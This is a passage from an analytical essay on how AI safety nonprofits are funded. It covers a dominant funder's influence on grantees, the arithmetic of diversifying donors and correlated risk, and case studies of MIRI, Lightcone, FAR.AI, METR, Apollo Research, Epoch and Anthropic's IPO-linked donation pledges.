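2. Their original plans were better.
3. Many grantees change in the same direction.
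4. The funder doesn't learn what it has displaced, so it can't correct the mistake.

Coefficient's own account supports the claim that grantees change at least the size of their plans. It is unknown how often they change what they work on.

The claim that the original plans were better is much harder to defend. Researchers know their own subject best, but a funder sees proposals from the whole field. It can tell a group that three others are already working on the same problem, or that a similar project failed for reasons nobody published. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and hears things in confidence that no single grantee would. Even Lewars, who wants more large funders, accepts that Coefficient and GiveWell can probably spend money more expertly today than anyone else in their fields.

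The NAACP's history is also inconclusive. Its schools campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, so it is hard to call the campaign a waste. Francis's complaint is about what the country lost when its leading civil rights group turned away from fighting racial violence, and nobody can know what that work would have achieved.

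A funder's guidance can improve every group's plan and still hurt the field if everyone follows it. Suppose ten groups each try a different approach to alignment, each with a 10% chance of working. The funder favors another approach with a 20% chance, which will work either for every group that tries it or for none.

| Groups that switch to the funder's approach | Chance that at least one approach works |
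|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 20% |

The funder is right about the approach, and the first group to switch to it raises the field's chance of success. By the time all ten have switched, that chance is less than a third of what it was before any of them switched. The example exaggerates the danger, because several groups working on one approach would probably improve its odds, and some of the original approaches may have had no chance. But it shows why even a funder with good judgment should worry about grantees who are too eager to agree.

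A single funder can guard against this by deliberately funding varied work. Resolution plans to do something similar internally by giving its research directors substantial freedom to choose their direction. Lewars doubts that this works as well as having separate funders, since colleagues in one office tend to think alike. That seems right for close calls, where one skeptical grantmaker can end a project that another would have backed.

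The funder depends on grantees speaking freely to find out what it has displaced. If they tell it only what they expect it to like, it will hear its own opinions repeated by people it considers independent experts and become more confident than it should be. The strategy meetings Lewars describes are a reason for concern even if the groups involved never changed a plan.

### How much shared aims explain

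Shared aims probably explain most of the agreement between Coefficient and its AI safety grantees. Many people on both sides worried about advanced AI long before there was much funding for AI safety work. Some moved between funders and grantees or sat on each other's boards. Someone who starts a group to study AI control has usually chosen the subject before meeting a grantmaker.

The 2024 Good Ventures exits provide some evidence for this. The Shrimp Welfare Project and Wild Animal Initiative kept working on the same causes after losing its funding, much as NGO2 did in Lebanon. However, the Navigation Fund was willing to fund that work, so the example doesn't show what the groups would have done without another funder. Both groups are also committed to a cause by name, unlike a general research institute.

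The aims that grantees share with a funder can also come partly from the funder. Coefficient pays for much of the training that brings people into the field, so some of its future grantees will have formed their views in programs it chose to fund. Those views may still be right, but agreement among AI safety groups is weaker evidence for an idea than it would be if the groups had formed their views independently.

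### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could learn a lot by comparing what groups worked on before and after their funder changed its priorities, for example by announcing that it wanted more research done by AI systems. They would need to include similar groups with other funders, because the whole field may be moving in the same direction for good reasons.

| | Share of work on the new priority before | Share two years later | Change |
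|---|---|---|---|
| The funder's existing grantees | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Similar groups with other funders | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

Most of the increase would have happened anyway, so only the extra 10 points could reasonably count as adaptation to the funder. The comparison should follow the same groups throughout, because adding new grantees would mix groups that changed their work to suit the funder with groups the funder chose because their work already fit. The comparison could start from the 2024 exits and the partial reversal in October 2025.

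Rejected proposals would help separate the processes further. A rejected group that later did the same work with someone else's money probably meant what it wrote, while one that came back with a new plan matching the funder's stated interests had probably adapted. Comparing first drafts with approved versions would also show how much change grantmakers ask for and whether they mostly change a project's size or its subject. Funders hold most of these documents and could share them in confidence with an outside researcher.

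The only way to find ideas that directors never put forward is to ask the directors. An anonymous survey could ask what they would do differently if they received the same budget for three years with no prospect of renewal from their main funder. If most wrote "nothing", the worry that directors plan around what they expect the funder to want would look exaggerated.

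## Other sources of money and what each costs

A second funder helps an organization only if the organization could survive losing the first. In the earlier example, where each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, a second equal and independent funder cuts the chance of losing everything from 10% to 1%, but brings an 18% chance of losing exactly half. More funders change the odds again:

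| Equal, independent funders | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing at least half the income | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% | 0.001% |

The third funder matters most to a group that could survive on two thirds of its income but not on half. Such a group is more likely to fail with two funders than with one, and much less likely to fail with three. The average yearly loss is 10% of income in every row. Having more funders makes losses smaller but more frequent, so a group with five should expect to lose at least one funder in about two years out of five.

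New funders also cost something to find and keep, and some cost a group part of its independence.

### Several foundations

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical research and runs workshops for AI safety researchers, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its main supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. SFF recommended about as much for all AI work that year, based on AI's 86% share of its funding in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, though FAR.AI's commitments may cover several years.

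FAR.AI didn't announce how much each supporter gave, so it's hard to judge how much it depends on any one of them. If all five supporters gave equal amounts, its concentration index would be 0.20. If Coefficient gave 90% and the other four split the rest equally, the index would be 0.81, equivalent to about 1.2 equal funders. A long list of supporters is weak evidence that a group could survive losing any one of them.

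FAR.AI says that diversified funding lets it offer long-term jobs, keep its research independent and survive changes in the funding environment. That is plausible, but FAR.AI is growing fast. It planned to go from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, start a technical governance team and support at least 20 fellows annually. If its budget doubles, a funder that could have covered a third of the old budget might cover only a sixth of the new one.

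Some of the new money also comes from the industry FAR.AI studies. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, supports the AI Safety Fund.

### Public appeals

In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped to raise $6 million and received $3.4 million, including a match from SFF. Two much larger gifts followed early in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

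| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the appeal | $1.8M | 11% |
| SFF's match | $1.6M | 10% |

MIRI roughly tripled its reserves, but the appeal did little to reduce its dependence on large donors. Moskovitz alone gave more than five times as much as the 350 donors combined. The appeal may still have helped attract the large gifts, since the anonymous donor offered the $2.9 million to complete MIRI's goal.

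Appeals are also hard to plan around. About 71% of the small donors' money arrived on or after December 25, and almost a third came on December 31. A director deciding in mid-December whether to hire someone would have seen less than $515,000 come in. Small donors can also be exposed to the same risk. MIRI has historically received substantial support from people with money in cryptocurrency, and thought that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced their giving.

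Lightcone Infrastructure relies much more heavily on appeals. Open Philanthropy's last support was $2.96 million over two years, or $1.48 million a year, and $370,000 of the total was an exit grant for work other than the forum LessWrong (*Lightcone Infrastructure general support (2023)*, 2023). Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 raised on one donation platform, nearly the same as Open Philanthropy's yearly support.

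Many donors together can therefore replace a large funder, but Lightcone has to persuade them again every year. It began this appeal with less than a month's money left, and Oliver Habryka, who runs it, wrote almost 15,000 words to make the case. Lightcone could also ask for help on a forum that about 4.2 million people used in 2025. Most groups have no such audience, and Apart's campaign had raised only $346 three weeks before it was due to close.

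### Governments

Government money is useful partly because it doesn't depend on one family's fortune. METR, which evaluates AI models, lists the UK government's AI Security Institute among its funders. METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. It doesn't publish either amount but describes the European contract as a small part of its income.

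A contract like this pays for help the government wants, so METR can't treat it as general support. Government funding can also end after an election or budget cut, however good the work is. But these risks are different from a fall in technology shares, so the money is more valuable as a second source than its size suggests.

An evaluator might hesitate to criticize a government that pays it. This conflict seems milder than being paid by the developer of the model it is testing, but it would matter if METR had to judge whether that government's rules were working.

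### AI companies

AI companies have plenty of money and good reasons to want outside evaluations. They also have reasons to prefer favorable ones.

METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to such donations if they stayed below half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers.

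The policy makes hiring harder. METR needs researchers who could work at the companies, and Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its recruitment as company pay soared. The stricter version probably forgoes more money than it used to, because company employees are now among the field's most promising new donors.

METR has still built an unusually broad donor base. It names more than a dozen supporters, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient isn't among those named, though METR says it has many others. This is good evidence that a leading AI safety group can find large donors other than Coefficient, but METR is one of the best-known groups in the field, and a new group would struggle to do the same.

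METR refuses money from AI companies, but it isn't fully independent of them. They give it access to their models and a significant amount of free use, which it needs for its research. This support doesn't appear as income, but it is a serious form of reliance under the definition of dependence used for donors, because nobody else can supply access to an unreleased model.

Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, takes nearly the opposite approach, generally asking the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four safeguards: Apollo rejects payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, removes staff from evaluations in which they have a financial interest, and turns down work that would misrepresent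 its research.

Those rules deal well with bias in a single contract. They do less about the pressure to win the next one, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else. If one company supplied 40% of an evaluator's income, the evaluator could depend on it just as a grantee depends on a foundation. Apollo compares evaluation to established industries, and auditors are also paid by the companies they audit. But auditors have more protection than an evaluator whose customers can go without, because the law requires many companies to hire an auditor.

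### Fees and contracts

Epoch AI earns some money from research for clients. Its *Support us* page lists model evaluations for the AI company xAI, a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic, research on training trends for the investor Sequoia, and consultations for the UK government, but doesn't give prices. Coefficient supplies about 96% of Epoch's listed donations, so fees would have to be large to reduce Epoch's dependence on it much.

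METR, another of Epoch's clients, paid for help building a software benchmark. That fee counts as earned income for Epoch, but the money came from METR's donors. If philanthropic funding for AI safety fell, Epoch could lose both grants and this kind of contract at the same time.

A dollar in fees replaces less than a dollar in grants, because the organization has to spend part of it on the client's work. If a contract costs 80 cents in staff time and other expenses for every dollar it brings in, a group would need $5 million of contracts to have $1 million left for research it chooses itself.

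Earned income can make a nonprofit look less dependent on donors than it is. Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven, took in about $3.2 million in 2025 but cost about $3.6 million, including mortgage interest, so donors had to cover its loss as well as the cost of LessWrong. Lightcone received about $3.1 million in donations. An index based on types of income would score this nearly even split at about 0.50, which suggests healthy variety.

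The campus is valuable for other reasons, and an organization may earn a profit on services it would have provided anyway. What Epoch learns from a client can also improve its public research. But a group that takes contracts only to reduce its dependence on donors may have less time for the work it was founded to do.

### Becoming a company

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. It said its main reasons were rising demand for its work and the need to grow. Its products include Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents.

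Before Apollo became a company, it had received grants, including $2,178,700 from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research general support*). As a company it could also sell shares, and the venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Apollo didn't announce the amount. Another investor, Macroscopic Ventures, also makes grants in AI safety, so equity can still come from the field's existing funders.

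Investors expect a return, which could pull Apollo toward products that sell rather than research that reduces risk. To guard against this, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for independent "mission directors", who may put the mission first. The board had three seats at the time, so mission directors would hold a third of the votes then and after an expansion to six. They could object to a decision but not outvote the other directors, unless Apollo gave them further powers.

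Luthien, another AI safety group becoming a public benefit corporation, relies more on its founders. It gives their shares seven votes each. It has also created a seat for a director chosen by an outside guardian, but it has put off filling it and set no deadline. Founders with strong control can resist investors, but the arrangement offers less protection if the founders themselves change their minds.

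Apollo's conversion also raised the question of who should benefit from work that donors had paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, then bought the property at that price. The nonprofit would spend its remaining money on its mission, but Apollo had not decided the nonprofit's long-term future.

Converting to a company reduced Apollo's need for donors, but it still expects philanthropy to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research. A converted group may also lose some potential funders, since grants to companies take more legal work and can be riskier for a charity. Groups that train students or lobby for legislation may have nothing to sell.

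### Why strong groups struggle to diversify

The blogger Scott Alexander named METR, Apollo and MATS among five groups that could absorb another $10 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, replied by explaining why groups that Coefficient rates highly can still be short of money. Some are trying to diversify their funding, he wrote, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer. Others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and some are waiting for its staff to have time to investigate them.

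A limit on one funder's share can keep a good group small. For example, if a group can raise $1 million from other donors and Coefficient would give up to $4 million, the limit could prevent the group from accepting the full $4 million.

| Most that Coefficient may supply | Coefficient's grant | Total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1M | $2M |
| 67% | $2M | $3M |
| 80% | $4M | $5M |

The group gives up $3 million a year by choosing the lowest limit over the highest. It would be less vulnerable if Coefficient left, but it would also do much less work while Coefficient was willing to pay. A group could accept the larger grant and spend the extra on projects with an end date, while keeping the cost of its core staff within the safer budget.

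Each additional funder also takes staff time for applications, reports and meetings. Some funders want different information, and their deadlines rarely match.

Having several willing funders can slow a grant down too. Suppose a group needs $500,000 and either of two funders would pay the whole amount if it had to, but each would rather the other paid so that it could support something else. If both wait three months, a group with five months of runway has only two left. Habryka wants to build a system in which funders could negotiate fair shares of a project's cost, which would help if they honestly revealed how much they were willing to give.

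Having more funders can also make it easier for a harmful project to get funded. If each of five funders has an independent 5% chance of backing it by mistake, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. Jack Lewars, who wants more large funders, accepts this risk and suggests that a handful of them compare notes. That should prevent some bad grants, but it also brings back some of the shared judgment that diversification was meant to avoid.

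### When funders share a risk

Two funders protect a group much less if their money rises and falls together. Correlation measures how closely two amounts move together, from 0 if their movements are unrelated to 1 if they always move in step. If two equally large funders vary equally from year to year, the variation in the group's total income is

σ × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

where σ is the variation with one funder and ρ is the correlation. With no correlation, the result is 0.71σ, a reduction of 29%. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.95σ, a reduction of only about 5%.

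| Correlation between funders | Reduction with two funders | Reduction with ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of equal funders could reduce the variation by only about 11%. Finding one donor with a different kind of wealth would help the group more than eight more of the same kind.

Correlation also reduces the protection a second funder gives in the earlier two-funder calculation. If each funder has a 10% chance of leaving and the two departures have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of losing both rises from 1% to 8.2%, close to the 10% chance of losing all funding with a single funder.

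Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between AI safety funders' grants. For yearly grants it is probably below 0.8, because foundations can keep their spending steady when share prices move. But that would be hard in a long slump, and much of the expected new money comes from the same few companies.

### Donations from AI company wealth

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price. That is about 60 times Manifund's forecast for all AI safety giving in 2026. However, the pledge covers every cause and has no published schedule, so a nonprofit can't use it to plan next year's budget.

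The shares have already moved a great deal. They opened at $111.50, well above the $83 offer price, and closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). That was 21% below the opening price. The table shows what the pledge would be worth at each of these prices, and after a hypothetical fall to 10% below the offer price:

| | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
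|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112B |
| Opening price, November 19 | $111.50 | $150B |
| Close, November 20 | $88.30 | $119B |
| 10% below the offer price (hypothetical) | $74.70 | $101B |

The fall between the first two trading days alone was about $31 billion, or 17 times the AI safety field's expected funding for 2026. A founder who plans to give over decades can ignore most of that fall, but it matters to a nonprofit that has hired people based on one year's gift.

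Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some shares could be traded from the first day, and more become available on December 15 and on three dates in January and February. The four later releases total up to 1.3 billion shares, less than a tenth of the 15.5 billion covered by lock-up agreements. A much larger release follows Anthropic's yearly results. MarketWatch's columnist, an investor, expects the added supply to push the price down. If so, many potential donors would be selling at the same time while the price falls.

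The delay could be awkward for groups that need money sooner. Wild Animal Initiative, one of the groups Good Ventures dropped, reported having replacement funding only through 2026. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects substantial new support for work on animals. But he says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

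Anthropic has matched early employees' donations at $3 for every $1, and roughly half of all employees take part in donation matching, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The company matches gifts of shares with more shares. At the 3-to-1 rate, charities receive $400,000 less when an employee gives $100,000 less in shares. Until the charities sell, the value of both the gift and the match depends on Anthropic's share price.

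Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but AI safety nonprofits shouldn't count on much of it. Olson reports that one suggested use is dealing with AI's effects on jobs, that Anthropic will keep much of its safety research inside the company, and that the fund's shares won't pay for lobbying.

Coefficient's main donors also have a link to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit received it, and Pollard gives no figure for the stake, so outsiders can't tell how much of Coefficient's future giving depends on it. If the proceeds go to AI safety, a group funded equally by Coefficient and Anthropic employees would be less diversified than it appears.

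Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Only part of the money would go to AI safety, but even a small part could transform the field.

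If AI companies' shares fell because AI was progressing slowly, the field might need less money anyway. A fall after a serious accident or a damning investigation would be worse, because demand for outside scrutiny would rise just as its funders became poorer. Donors would also have a financial interest in what investigators found. At the offer price, a report that lowered Anthropic's shares by 1% would cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.1 billion.

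METR refuses donations from AI company employees, which protects its credibility and also keeps it from relying directly on the value of shares in the companies it evaluates. Some of its institutional funders may still hold those shares.

### When one funder is enough

A group with a committed funder may be better off relying on that funder alone if looking for others would cost more than the protection is worth. Suppose a group spends $2 million a year, could survive on half that, and would lose $4 million worth of future work if it closed. Finding and keeping a second funder who gives as much as the first would take $150,000 of staff time a year.

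| | Chance of losing everything | Expected yearly loss | Saving compared with one funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | $400,000 | – |
| Two independent funders | 1% | $40,000 | $360,000 |
| Two funders, correlation of 0.8 | 8.2% | $328,000 | $72,000 |

The second funder is well worth the $150,000 cost if its decisions are independent of the first funder's. If their decisions are closely correlated, the group would spend that money to avoid an expected loss of $72,000. The cost would also exceed the benefit if the original funder had only a 2% chance of leaving, since the expected loss would then be at most $80,000.

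These figures leave out the cost of losing half the income, and including it would make a second funder less attractive. They also leave out what the group might gain from being able to disagree with its main funder. Studies of other nonprofits can't fill in the missing numbers, because they mostly compare types of income rather than individual donors.

The group could instead save the $150,000 each year, which would add a little less than one month of reserves at its current spending. Reserves protect the group if any funder leaves, or if several leave at once, but saving six months' costs would take almost seven years. Asking its existing funder for a longer grant or a promise of notice might achieve more at almost no cost.

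MIRI put off a planned fundraiser in 2024 because it already had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). This was reasonable, since a group with that much money can spend its staff's time on its work and still start fundraising while it has a choice of funders. Waiting is much riskier for a group with six months of money left, because even a willing new donor may take longer than that to pay.
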